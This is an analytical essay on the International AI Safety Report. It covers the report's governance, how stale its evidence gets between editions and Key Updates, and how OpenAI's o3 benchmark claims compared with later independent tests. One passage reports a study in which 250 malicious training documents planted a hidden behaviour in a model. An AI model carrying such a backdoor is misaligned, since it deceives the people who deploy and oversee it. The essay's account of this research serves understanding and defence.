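# Key Updates and Publication Lag in the International AI Safety Report

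## The International AI Safety Report and how an edition is made

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose artificial intelligence, the kind of AI behind products like ChatGPT. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. About 30 governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominate experts to advise him.

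The International AI Safety Report summarises published research for governments, and its writers run no experiments. The second full edition took about a year from first planning to release, and AI changes a good deal in that time. In December 2024, OpenAI announced results from o3, a much stronger model, after the team had stopped work on the first full edition. In the autumn of 2025, the team began to publish shorter reports, called Key Updates, between full editions. Whether those updates kept the assessment current depends partly on how fast AI moved and partly on how the team makes an edition.

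### Mandate and governance

The series began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, the countries present agreed to support a report on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable systems of the time. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. The authors would summarise the best existing research instead of producing new material, identify where more was needed, and publish before the next summit. They would not make policy or regulatory recommendations.

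The ban on recommendations still holds, and the writers keep to it even where a recommendation would be easy to make. In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list tax credits, public procurement and liability rules as ways for a government to get companies to invest in protecting society from AI-related shocks, without telling governments which to choose. They aim to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Because the report describes evidence instead of giving advice, the age of that evidence matters more than it would in a policy paper. Advice to build up a testing agency might stay sound after the data behind it is out of date, but a description of what AI can currently do goes out of date with its data.

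The UK government commissioned the series and provides operational support. Most of the secretariat works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025), a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that also tests leading AI systems before companies release them. The rest works at Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio is scientific adviser. For the second full edition, the secretariat had nine people at AISI and five at Mila. According to the UK government's January 2025 press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the UK would keep the secretariat until governments agreed on a long-term international home. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) confirms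 that the secretariat had not moved a year later.

The UK government chose the chair, houses most of the staff and owns the copyright, but on paper the text is very independent. No government has a veto, and the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of principles and procedures, gives the Chair the final decision on scope, writers and wording. In the foreword to the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) writes that it was important to him that the UK agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". The UK government also maintains that neither industry nor government influenced the content. These are the parties' own accounts, and the secretariat does take part in the process by collating the government nominees' comments and coordinating the edits that follow.

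This arrangement had produced five publications by February 2026. An Interim Report appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. More than 70 experts contributed to it, according to Bengio in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full edition, with 96 experts, followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The First and Second Key Updates came out in October and November 2025, and the second full edition in February 2026, before the India summit.

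### What the writers assess

All of these documents discuss general-purpose AI, which is AI that can do many kinds of tasks instead of one. ChatGPT, for example, can draft a letter, correct a computer program and explain a tax form, whereas a chess program only plays chess.

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed set of tasks. In 2025, leading models were scoring above 80% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions. A high score can mislead, because the questions may have been in the model's training data and because real work is messier than a test.

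A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Bengio and colleagues, who call these models "reasoning systems", compare how two systems answer a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it. The ordinary system immediately gives a wrong answer, a sugar cube. The reasoning system considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checks each against the clues and settles on a coffee bean.

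Those extra steps use computing power when the model is run, which engineers call inference. Inference scaling means giving a model more of that power so that it does better. For example, a model called s1 scored substantially higher on competition mathematics when researchers let it compute for longer. A model's abilities can therefore improve after training just because someone spends more on running it, which matters for any attempt to keep an assessment up to date.

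An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal with little human oversight, using tools such as a web browser or a file system. Manus, one popular agent, can search the web, write software and buy things online.

The time horizon measures an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, counted in the time a human would need. In the evidence that Bengio and colleagues gathered up to late 2025, the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person a little over two hours, but reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The horizon at 80% success had been doubling roughly every seven months.

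Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example. Outside researchers and small companies benefit from such models, but a developer can't recall one after releasing it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

### From plan to publication

The second full edition began with a planning phase from February to July 2025. At this stage, the Chair sets the scope and chooses the writers, while the secretariat handles recruitment. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, the lead writer and scientific lead of the first full edition, advised Bengio throughout this phase.

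The main decision about scope was to narrow the second full edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. It leaves out the first full edition's sections on bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio's stated reasons are that uncertainty about emerging risks is high and that other bodies can cover the other topics. The main one is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate group that Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa and that released a preliminary report in July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

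A writing team then drafts the report. For the second full edition, the team had more than 30 members, including two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and three chapter leads. Most members came from universities, think tanks and research groups. The finished text has more than 1,400 numbered references, with an asterisk on each one that comes from a for-profit AI company or mostly from its staff. The 2024 procedures allow the writers to cite work that has not been peer reviewed if it is of high quality. The stated reason is the pace of the field. Without this allowance, the writers would have to leave out much of the newest evidence, including AI companies' documentation of their own models.

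Early drafts then go to outside specialists in each subject. The acknowledgements of the second full edition name about 70 "informal reviewers", among them the labour economist David Autor and the policy researcher Helen Toner. After the specialists have commented, the team assembles the parts into one consolidated draft and sends it to a much wider circle:

- the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are the nominees of governments and international organisations
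- the senior advisers, 24 researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Daron Acemoglu
- about 30 civil society organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla
- 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Some of these companies built the systems that the edition assesses, which is awkward, but they also know things about those systems that outsiders don't. The writers don't have to accept comments from the companies or from the Panel, which gives "technical feedback only".

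The 2024 procedures require at least two Panel meetings for each report, and the Chair and secretariat must try to bring the members to a consensus. If they can't, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees may have the dissent recorded in a footnote or an appendix. Officials wrote these rules for the Interim Report and the first full edition. But the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a web page last updated in July 2025, still describes the same way of handling dissent and mentions the upcoming second edition.

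Citation checks, copyediting and forewords from ministers follow, and the edition is published shortly before a summit, which is the real deadline. In February 2024 the UK planned to publish a report in the last quarter of that year. That report became the first full edition and appeared on 29 January 2025, the month before governments met in Paris. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* reports that governments have announced hosts through 2028, so the summits will probably keep setting the publication schedule.

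### Where the time goes

Planning took most of six months, but it does little to make the evidence out of date, because the writers can keep adding new studies long afterwards. The later steps are a bigger problem for a fast-moving subject. Dozens of people and organisations need time to read a long technical document, their comments arrive in bulk and sometimes conflict, and the Panel has to see the text again. If the team adds a paragraph after a draft has gone out for review, it can send the new text to the reviewers, which takes longer, or publish it without the full review. For o3, Bengio instead added a signed Chair's note, separate from the main text.

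Governments have reasons to want the review, although dropping most of it would be quicker. A minister has little reason to trust a document that another country's government commissioned, but has more if the minister's own nominee has read the drafts and could object in print. Panel members are also expected to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page. For example, the Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents the second full edition to Australians and names the country's Panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, along with four Australian organisations that contributed.

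Bengio and colleagues describe the benefit as a common scientific foundation that each government can use to act on its own community's values. That foundation is worth more if rival powers take part, and both China and the United States had nominees on the Panel for the first full edition. The review process has not been enough to keep every country involved. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations with a nominee for the second full edition, one fewer than before, and the United States is not among them.

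## What publication lag is and how to measure it

People who call the International AI Safety Report out of date might mean that the team took too long to publish it, that the team published it a year ago and hasn't replaced it, or that researchers haven't yet done the studies it would need to summarise. Publishing faster helps with the first two problems but not the third, so it helps to separate the delays before measuring them.

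### Five terms for time

The evidence cut-off is the date after which writers add no new evidence to a document. For the first full edition, Bengio gives the end of the writing period as 5 December 2024. For the second, Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence "published before December 2025", which excludes anything published from 1 December onward. The two dates aren't exactly comparable, because a writer who finished a chapter on 5 December may have stopped looking for new studies some weeks before. Parts of the first full edition therefore probably had an earlier cut-off than the official one.

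Publication lag is the time from the evidence cut-off to publication. The publication interval is the time from one publication in the series to the next. This interval was 370 days between the first and second full editions.

Readers need to know the age of the evidence, which is the time from the cut-off to the day they use the document. The first full edition had a publication lag of 55 days, so its newest evidence was 55 days old on release day. For a civil servant who opened it 153 days later, on 1 July 2025, that evidence was 208 days old.

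Even those figures understate the age of the evidence, because a cut-off limits how new the evidence can be, not how old. The First Key Update, published in October 2025, cites a finding that AI-written code runs at least three times slower than code written by people. That finding comes from a February 2024 preprint, which was then about 20 months old. All the ages calculated below are therefore minimums.

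The evidence delay is the time between a change in AI and the first sound studies of its effects. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2025, 33 months later, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published data suggesting that employment was falling among young workers in jobs that AI affects heavily. The First Key Update cited their study about two months after that. If the update had come out the day after the study, governments would have heard about the finding only about two months sooner. Part of the 33-month delay was unavoidable, since employers had to change their hiring before anyone could measure the change.

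Experiments can be quicker, but the technology may change while researchers study it. In July 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published a trial of AI tools from early 2025. The 16 experienced programmers in the trial took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they used the tools. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later, and the evidence delay began again for anyone who wanted to know whether GPT-5 made programmers faster.

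Research on safeguards has the same difficulty. In the Second Key Update, Bengio partly attributes the thin evidence on how well safeguards work in practice to how quickly companies develop and release models. Researchers struggle to test a safeguard under realistic conditions, or collect systematic data on it, before the model changes. The UN panel that Bengio co-chairs has the same concern. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that the panel had warned it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

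A team that publishes quickly also has to rely on whoever has evidence early, often the developer. Of the 168 references in the First Key Update, 44 have the asterisk that marks AI-company sources. The passage on why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards against biological and chemical misuse relies entirely on those companies' own documents. This may be a reasonable trade-off for speed, but readers should know that the newest evidence is often not independent. Similarly, Bengio could add o3's test scores to the first full edition within weeks but had nothing to add about its effects in the real world.

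### Cut-offs and release dates

DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the UK science department's web page for the first full edition, gives its release date as 29 January 2025. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report released the second edition on 3 February 2026. The dates of the two key updates come from two web pages by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025). The table leaves out the Interim Report of May 2024, which came before the series took its present form.

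| Publication | Evidence cut-off | Release date | Publication lag | Time since previous publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First full edition | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 55 days | about 8 months |
| First Key Update | September 2025 or later (estimate) | 15 October 2025 | at most about 45 days | 259 days |
| Second Key Update | October 2025 or later (estimate) | 25 November 2025 | at most about 7 weeks | 41 days |
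| Second full edition | 1 December 2025 | 3 February 2026 | about 64 days | 70 days |

The cut-offs for the two updates are estimates. The First Key Update doesn't state one anywhere, and neither the foreword nor the introduction of the Second Key Update gives one. The First Key Update does date some individual claims. For example, it gives the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, as about 26% "as of August 2025".

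When a document doesn't state a cut-off, the best substitute is the date of its newest source. The writers were still taking evidence when that source appeared, so its date gives the earliest possible cut-off and the longest possible lag. In the First Key Update, the newest source with a clear date is a preprint on software engineering with AI agents, which Ahmed Hassan and colleagues posted in September 2025. Several other sources date from August, including an Anthropic report on criminal uses of its models. The cut-off therefore fell in September at the earliest, and the lag was at most about 45 days. The lag could have been much shorter if the team kept looking until late September and found nothing it wanted to add.

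The Second Key Update describes an experiment in which 250 malicious documents, inserted into a model's training data, were enough to plant a hidden behaviour. Researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute released that work in early October 2025, about seven weeks before the update. The Second Key Update also cites the First, which came out on 15 October, but that citation is of little use for measuring lag because the same team wrote both and could cite the earlier one before it was public.

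The updates might have a much shorter lag than the full editions because shorter documents need less reviewing. The estimates are consistent with this but don't establish it. At the upper limit of its estimated lag, the First Key Update was only 10 days faster than the first full edition. The second full edition was about nine days slower than the first, despite a narrower scope and a year of practice. The team may have got better at publishing quickly, but these dates provide little evidence of it.

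#### Has there been an update since February 2026?

There has apparently been no third Key Update. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources last changed its page on 1 June 2026, and the page still describes the November document as the "second of 2 key updates". This is weak evidence on its own, because the department is counting updates to the January 2025 edition and may not have revised the sentence for the new edition. But there is also no sign of a press release or news story announcing a third update, and the team publicly announced both earlier ones. A short, unpublicised update could still have been missed, since DSIT says new material now goes on the series' own website.

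Bengio's descriptions of the plan don't settle whether the updates will be a permanent practice or last only one year. In the foreword to the First Key Update, he says the team issues the updates "between full editions", which sounds permanent. In AAP's November 2025 press release, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, he says the aim is to give decision-makers timely updates continually, but "in advance of the second International AI Safety Report", which a reader could take as a promise for one year only. The UN panel's preliminary report doesn't count as an update, because it belongs to a different series.

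If no update has followed the second full edition, the newest evidence in the series was 369 days old on 5 December 2026, 305 days after that edition came out. In 2025, the First Key Update came out 259 days after the first full edition.

### How old the evidence is on an average day

Let L be the publication lag and T the publication interval, both in days. On the day an edition comes out, its newest evidence is L days old. The evidence then gets a day older every day until the next edition replaces it, when it is L + T days old. Since the age rises in a straight line, its average over the whole period is halfway between the two:

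average age = L + T/2

For the first full edition, L was 55 days and T was 370 days, so the average age was 55 + 370/2 = 240 days. If a government consulted the edition on a random day between January 2025 and February 2026 and had nothing newer, its most recent evidence was on average about eight months old. Just before the second full edition appeared, that evidence was 425 days old.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, blame the annual publication schedule for the problem. The formula supports this, since the interval between editions accounts for 185 of the 240 days. Halving the publication lag alone would have reduced the average by only 27 days, and the team would have had to finish the final reviewing and checking in less than four weeks. Publishing full editions twice as often would have reduced the average by 92 days, but each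 edition takes about a year to plan and write.

An update is a cheaper way to shorten the interval. Suppose that one comes out *a* days after a full edition and *b* days before the next, with the same publication lag. The average age is L + a/2 in the first stretch and L + b/2 in the second. Weighting each stretch by its length gives an overall average of L + (a² + b²)/2T. Because a and b add up to T, this is the same as

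average age = L + T/2 − ab/T

so the update saves ab/T days. The saving is largest when a and b are equal, and it shrinks towards nothing as the update gets close to either edition.

The First Key Update came 259 days after one full edition and 111 days before the next. It lowered the average from 240 days to about 159 for the subjects it covers. Its timing accounts for 259 × 111 / 370, or about 78 days, of that reduction. Its shorter lag accounts for about 3 more, assuming the longest lag that its references allow. The result doesn't depend much on the estimated cut-off. If the update included evidence up to the last day of September, the average would be about 150 days.

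With the same 45-day lag, an update published halfway through the period, on 2 August 2025, would have lowered the average to about 143 days. But the formula treats every day as equally eventful, which wasn't true of the summer of 2025. With a cut-off in mid-June, that update would have missed the gold-medal scores that AI systems reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July and the release of GPT-5 in August, both of which the First Key Update covers. Waiting until October raised the average by 16 days but made the update more informative, which seems like a reasonable trade if the team could only manage one update on capabilities.

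Some subjects benefited more than others. The Second Key Update, which covers safeguards and risk management, came 300 days after the first full edition and only 70 days before the second. It reduced the average age of the material on those subjects from 240 days to about 182. Subjects outside both updates did not benefit, including societal resilience (society's ability to absorb and recover from AI-related harm), which Bengio explicitly left for the second full edition. Two updates on the same subject, spread evenly through the year, would have kept it more current than a single update did, but half of the material would then have had no update.

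More updates would reduce the average age of the evidence, but each additional update would help less. Three evenly spaced updates a year, each with a lag of 55 days, would bring the average down to about 101 days, and eleven would bring it to about 70. The average can't go below 55 days because the evidence in each new document is already that old when it comes out. Publication lag accounts for a small part of the average age for an annual report, but would account for most of it for a monthly one. Moving to monthly updates without shortening the lag would therefore take a lot of effort for a small further reduction.

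### From days to capability

A delay of 240 days would hardly matter in a field where little changes in a year. To see how much it matters here, one needs a rate of change, and the time horizon is a convenient measure because it has grown at a fairly steady rate. If the horizon doubles every D days, then over A days it grows by a factor of

2^(A/D)

The series uses time horizon data collected by METR. The First Key Update cites METR's finding that the horizon at 50% success rose from 18 minutes to over 2 hours in a year. An increase from 18 minutes to exactly 2 hours is about 2.7 doublings, or one every 133 days. The actual horizon was somewhat longer than 2 hours, so 130 days is a fair round number. This estimate uses only two data points, so METR's own fitted trends, which use many models, may differ.

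Bengio and colleagues give a doubling time of seven months, or about 213 days, for the horizon at 80% success, which is slower than the rate for the 50% horizon. This fits their other figure for reliable performance, that agents went from tasks of under 10 minutes to tasks of about half an hour in a year. Which rate to use depends on the purpose. The 50% horizon is probably the better choice for somebody worried about what an attacker could do with many attempts, while the 80% horizon is more useful to an employer who needs an agent to get things right.

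In 240 days, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6 at the faster rate and 2.2 at the slower rate. In the 159 days that the First Key Update made possible, it would grow by a factor of 2.3 at the faster rate and 1.7 at the slower rate. So on an average day, a reader who had the update was still behind, but at the faster rate the gap was roughly one doubling instead of nearly two.

The average age slightly understates the problem. Growth compounds, so the last few months before a new edition raise the average growth factor more than the first few months lower it. With a doubling time of 130 days, averaging the growth factor over every day of the period, instead of averaging the age first, gives about 4.2 for the first full edition alone and about 2.5 with the First Key Update. By this measure, the update helped more than the simple average suggests, because it replaced the edition during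 the months when the edition would have been oldest.

These factors come from software and reasoning tasks and may not hold elsewhere. Bengio mentions preliminary signs of similar growth in other areas, such as using a computer by looking at the screen, but the systems perform worse there and the evidence is weaker. Longer horizons on test tasks also don't translate directly into useful work. In a simulated software company, the best agents completed only 30% of 175 office tasks, such as gathering information and writing emails.

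The factor of 3.6 is a rough warning about statements of what the best systems can or can't yet do. It doesn't mean that the edition was 3.6 times as wrong, because most of its content has nothing to do with time horizons. For example, a developer can't recall an open-weight model after release, which was as true in December 2025 as a year earlier. Measuring how long individual findings lasted requires checking each one.

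### The age of the evidence on decision days

The newest evidence may be older or more recent than average when a government makes a decision, so the table below gives its age at the time of four real decisions or meetings. This is the age of the newest evidence in the series. The last column shows how much the time horizon would have grown over that many days, first with a doubling time of seven months and then with one of 130 days. For the two dates in 2026, this assumes that the trends of 2025 continued.

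| Event | Date | Newest publication | Age of the evidence | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit opens | 10 February 2025 | First full edition | 67 days | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| California's governor signs SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | First full edition | 298 days | 2.6 to 4.9 times |
| India summit opens | 16 February 2026 | Second full edition | 77 days | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
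| US restricts access to Anthropic's models | 12 June 2026 | Second full edition | 193 days | 1.9 to 2.8 times |

The series' evidence is most current at summits because the team plans its full editions around them. The first full edition came out 12 days before the Paris summit and the second 13 days before the one in India. At both summits, almost all of the evidence's age was publication lag. Halving the lag would have cut that age in Paris from 67 days to about 40. The advice that the lag hardly matters is therefore right for someone who uses an edition throughout the year but wrong for a summit delegate. Both o3 and DeepSeek's R1 appeared during the 67 days before the Paris summit.

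The timing was worse for California's SB 53, which makes large AI developers report serious incidents and publish safety frameworks, documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of their models. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, the newest evidence in the series was nearly ten months old, and the First Key Update was still 16 days away. The team covered safety frameworks in the Second Key Update, which came out 57 days after the signing and reported that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025.

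The signing date is also a generous deadline, because the legislature had passed the bill about two weeks earlier. To be useful to legislators, an update would have had to come out over the summer. The halfway date of 2 August would have been early enough, and on the day of the signing its evidence would have been about 103 days old instead of 298. The October update was more informative than an August one would have been, but it came too late for the legislature's September vote. The team couldn't have planned for every legislature, and California isn't a member of its Panel. But lawmakers' calendars are public, and most of them aren't tied to the summits.

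*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the American case from 2026, a government directive asking Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of national security concerns about their cyber capabilities. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) dates the Commerce Department's use of export controls to 12 June. If no Key Update came out in the spring, the newest evidence in the series was 193 days old on that date. That is below the average for the first full edition, but the second edition could hardly have helped with this decision. Its list of leading language systems includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic, and it leaves open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. An official assessing what Mythos 5 could do to a computer network would have found only general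 background there.

These figures describe what was available. They don't show whether anyone in Paris, Sacramento or Washington read the report, or whether a more current one would have changed a vote. Officials also get briefings from companies and from their own agencies. Hiscott and colleagues report that when OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 shortly afterwards, the US government asked it to start with a preview for "trusted partners" only, to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. A government that can arrange such tests needs a current synthesis much less than one that has to rely on what others publish.

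## Results that arrive between drafting and publication: OpenAI's o3 and the January 2025 edition

Two important models appeared during the first full edition's 55-day publication lag, and one of them cast doubt on parts of the finished text.

### Eight weeks in the winter of 2024–25

Bengio's team stopped writing on 5 December 2024. OpenAI released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model, the same day, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The edition already covered o1 because OpenAI had published early results in September. The US and UK AI safety institutes had jointly tested the full model before its release, but their findings came out too late for the edition, even though the UK institute housed part of the secretariat.

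OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. It published test scores but did not release the model, though safety researchers could apply to test it, according to software developer Simon Willison's livestream notes. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and anyone could download it. The edition came out on 29 January, 40 days after the o3 announcement, and governments met in Paris on 10 February. OpenAI released o3 to customers on 16 April.

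### What OpenAI announced

Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* lists the announced scores. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives the earlier ARC-AGI results.

| Test | What it involves | Before o3 | o3 as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Working out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples | 53% (o1: 32%) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power |
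| FrontierMath | Unpublished mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days | about 2% | 25.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in open-source software | 48.9% (o1) | 71.7% |
| AIME 2024 | A competition exam for elite mathematics students | 83.3% (o1) | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 78.0% (o1) | 87.7% |

For SWE-bench Verified, o1 is a slightly flattering comparison, because the best system at the start of December had reached about 55%.

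Earlier models had solved very few of the problems in FrontierMath. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that more than 60 mathematicians had contributed to its several hundred problems. OpenAI ran this test itself. Mark Chen, its research chief, said during the livestream that o3 had scored above 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as BusinessGhana later reported. This means that OpenAI had let the model use an unusual amount of computing power on each problem.

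The ARC-AGI result was more surprising. François Chollet designed the test to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A model can't get far by remembering facts. OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), an analysis by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test.

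ARC Prize measured o3's scores itself rather than relying on OpenAI's word, but the scores depended heavily on spending. The model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, which ARC Prize now estimates cost $26 a puzzle. It scored 87.5% with 1,024 samples per puzzle, which took about 172 times as much computing power and cost $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. On a set of 100 puzzles, the more expensive run cost about $453,000 more and got about 12 more right. OpenAI had also trained the model on 75% of the test's public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company knew how much that had helped.

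### What Bengio claimed and declined to claim

The Chair's note comes before the key findings and fills less than two pages, including a chart of test scores since June 2023. Bengio writes that o3 did much better than any previous model on several of the field's hardest tests, and on some of them outperformed many but not all human experts. He includes himself among the experts who until recently thought the ARC-AGI result was out of reach.

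Bengio concludes that the pace of AI progress "may remain high or even accelerate" and that inference scaling may overcome some limits of earlier models. Inference scaling makes a model more expensive to use, which might have kept most people from using o3's abilities, but he cites R1 as evidence that researchers were bringing the cost down.

That is all he writes about R1. He doesn't mention that it is an open-weight model, although the edition has a separate section on the risks of such models. For a government worried about misuse, a strong reasoning model that anyone could already download was arguably a more immediate concern than one OpenAI hadn't released.

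Bengio is much more restrained about risk. He mentions that progress in science and programming had previously produced more evidence of cyber and biological risks, and that o3 could also help defenders. He asks readers of the edition's risk assessments to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote them, but he doesn't revise any of the assessments. He writes that there was no public information about how o3 performed in real-world use, and nothing to confirm or rule out "major novel and/or immediate risks".

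This was a fair description of the evidence, but an official who wanted to know, for example, whether the paragraph on cyberattacks still held had to guess how much a higher programming score should change it. The footnotes pointing to the note didn't help much. They appear on three key findings: that capabilities had increased rapidly, that future progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, and that governments face an evidence dilemma. The key finding on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control has no such footnote, and neither do the executive summary's paragraphs on those risks. A reader who went straight to those passages could have missed the warning Bengio meant for them.

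He also didn't mention in the note that OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles or that it had paid for FrontierMath. The funding was only just becoming widely known. Fortune (2025) covered it on 21 January, eight days before the edition came out. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, by Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, confirms that OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems and concedes that Epoch AI hadn't been clear enough about this. None of this proves that the score was wrong, but a reader would want to know that the company was reporting its result on a test it paid for.

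Some readers mistook Bengio's note on o3 for an assessment. TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* says o3 was assessed as part of the report, but Bengio had only passed on early scores and explained why nobody could yet assess the risks.

### Which passages o3 made doubtful

The edition's section on current capabilities covers only systems that the public can use. That excluded o3, so most of the section's statements about those systems were still correct on 29 January. But they were a poor guide to the best AI in existence, which many readers probably thought they described.

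The passages on programming were the most out of date. The International AI Safety Report says that o1 could resolve 41% of a sample of real software tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub, and that the best score on a similar set rose from 22% to 45% between April and August 2024. OpenAI was now reporting 71.7% for o3. The section also lists what most experts agreed AI could do, including solving textbook mathematics and science problems "at up to a graduate level". Solving a quarter of FrontierMath, as OpenAI reported for o3, goes well beyond textbook problems.

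The edition's chart of PhD-level science scores ends with an early version of o1 at 70%, about level with human experts. OpenAI's score of 87.7% for o3 made that finding out of date. The gain was about nine points by OpenAI's own figures, which included 78.3% for the same early version of o1. Comparing o3's score with the chart's 70%, which came from Epoch AI, makes the gain look about twice as large, at 18 points.

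The edition also reports a disagreement about whether AI can reason. Some of the scientists it cites argue that AI lacks humans' capacity for abstract reasoning, and others that language models can't perform "genuine logical reasoning". I think o3's results weakened these positions without refuting them. Chollet had long maintained that language models couldn't adapt to new kinds of problem, and he now wrote that o3 had fixed this. But he also thought that developers couldn't have got the same result by putting more computing power into GPT-4, because a new idea was necessary. And o3 still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

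### Which passages o3 left standing

The January 2025 edition also reports that most experts agreed AI couldn't do useful household work with a robot, consistently avoid false statements or carry out projects lasting several days. The o3 results don't contradict this, because none of the five tests measures these abilities. Later evidence supports the claim about long projects, since the best agents' time horizon in August 2025 was just over two hours, still far short of several days.

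The edition also describes research in which capabilities rise roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used at inference, so each doubling yields about the same gain. The ARC-AGI scores are consistent with this, though two measurements can't establish a curve. The score rose by 11.8 points with 172 times as much computing power (about 7.4 doublings), or about 1.6 points per doubling.

The forecast that progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid was also safe, because almost no result could contradict it. o3 made the slow scenario less likely, but the forecast gave no probabilities, so readers couldn't tell by how much. The warning that results of AI tests often fail to replicate on new data was more useful, and o3 became an example of this within three months.

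### What happened when other people tested o3

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days after announcing it. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath result. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) also reports a large drop, with the released model scoring 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score. The medium score only matches the best result from before o3, though that result came from a system built for the test, and o3 is a general product.

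The drop was much smaller on other tests. Beebom reports that the released model scored 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 83.3% on GPQA Diamond. The table compares the released model with the announced one. Its last column shows the share of the announced improvement over o1's score (or, for FrontierMath, over the previous best) that remained in April.

| Test | Starting point | Announced, December 2024 | Released, April 2025 | Share of the improvement left |
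|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 48.9% | 71.7% | 69.1% | 89% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 87.7% | 83.3% | 55% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 32% | 75.7% | 53% | 48% |
| FrontierMath | about 2% | 25.2% | about 10% | about 34% |

These comparisons are rough. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI (2025) used a fixed set of 477 tasks and left out 23 that wouldn't run on its systems. FrontierMath had a different number of problems by April. For ARC-AGI, the table uses the cheaper of the two December runs, and the drop from the more expensive run was larger.

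The results differed mainly because the models did. OpenAI told ARC Prize that customers wouldn't get as much computing power as the December version had used. The company had also adapted the released model for chat and other products, and hadn't trained it directly on ARC-AGI puzzles. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the changes made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology. OpenAI's December results for FrontierMath included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, as BusinessGhana points out, so the company hadn't necessarily misled anyone, although the higher figure made the headlines.

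Bengio's main claim still held. Even the released o3 was clearly better than o1 at programming and science, and it scored about five times the previous best on FrontierMath. The "breakthrough" he described in abstract reasoning was also real, since ARC Prize had measured it, but the system that achieved it was not for sale. The December scores are still relevant to national security, because a state looking for software vulnerabilities might pay thousands of dollars for each attempt, while the April scores are more relevant to an employer deciding whether to automate office work.

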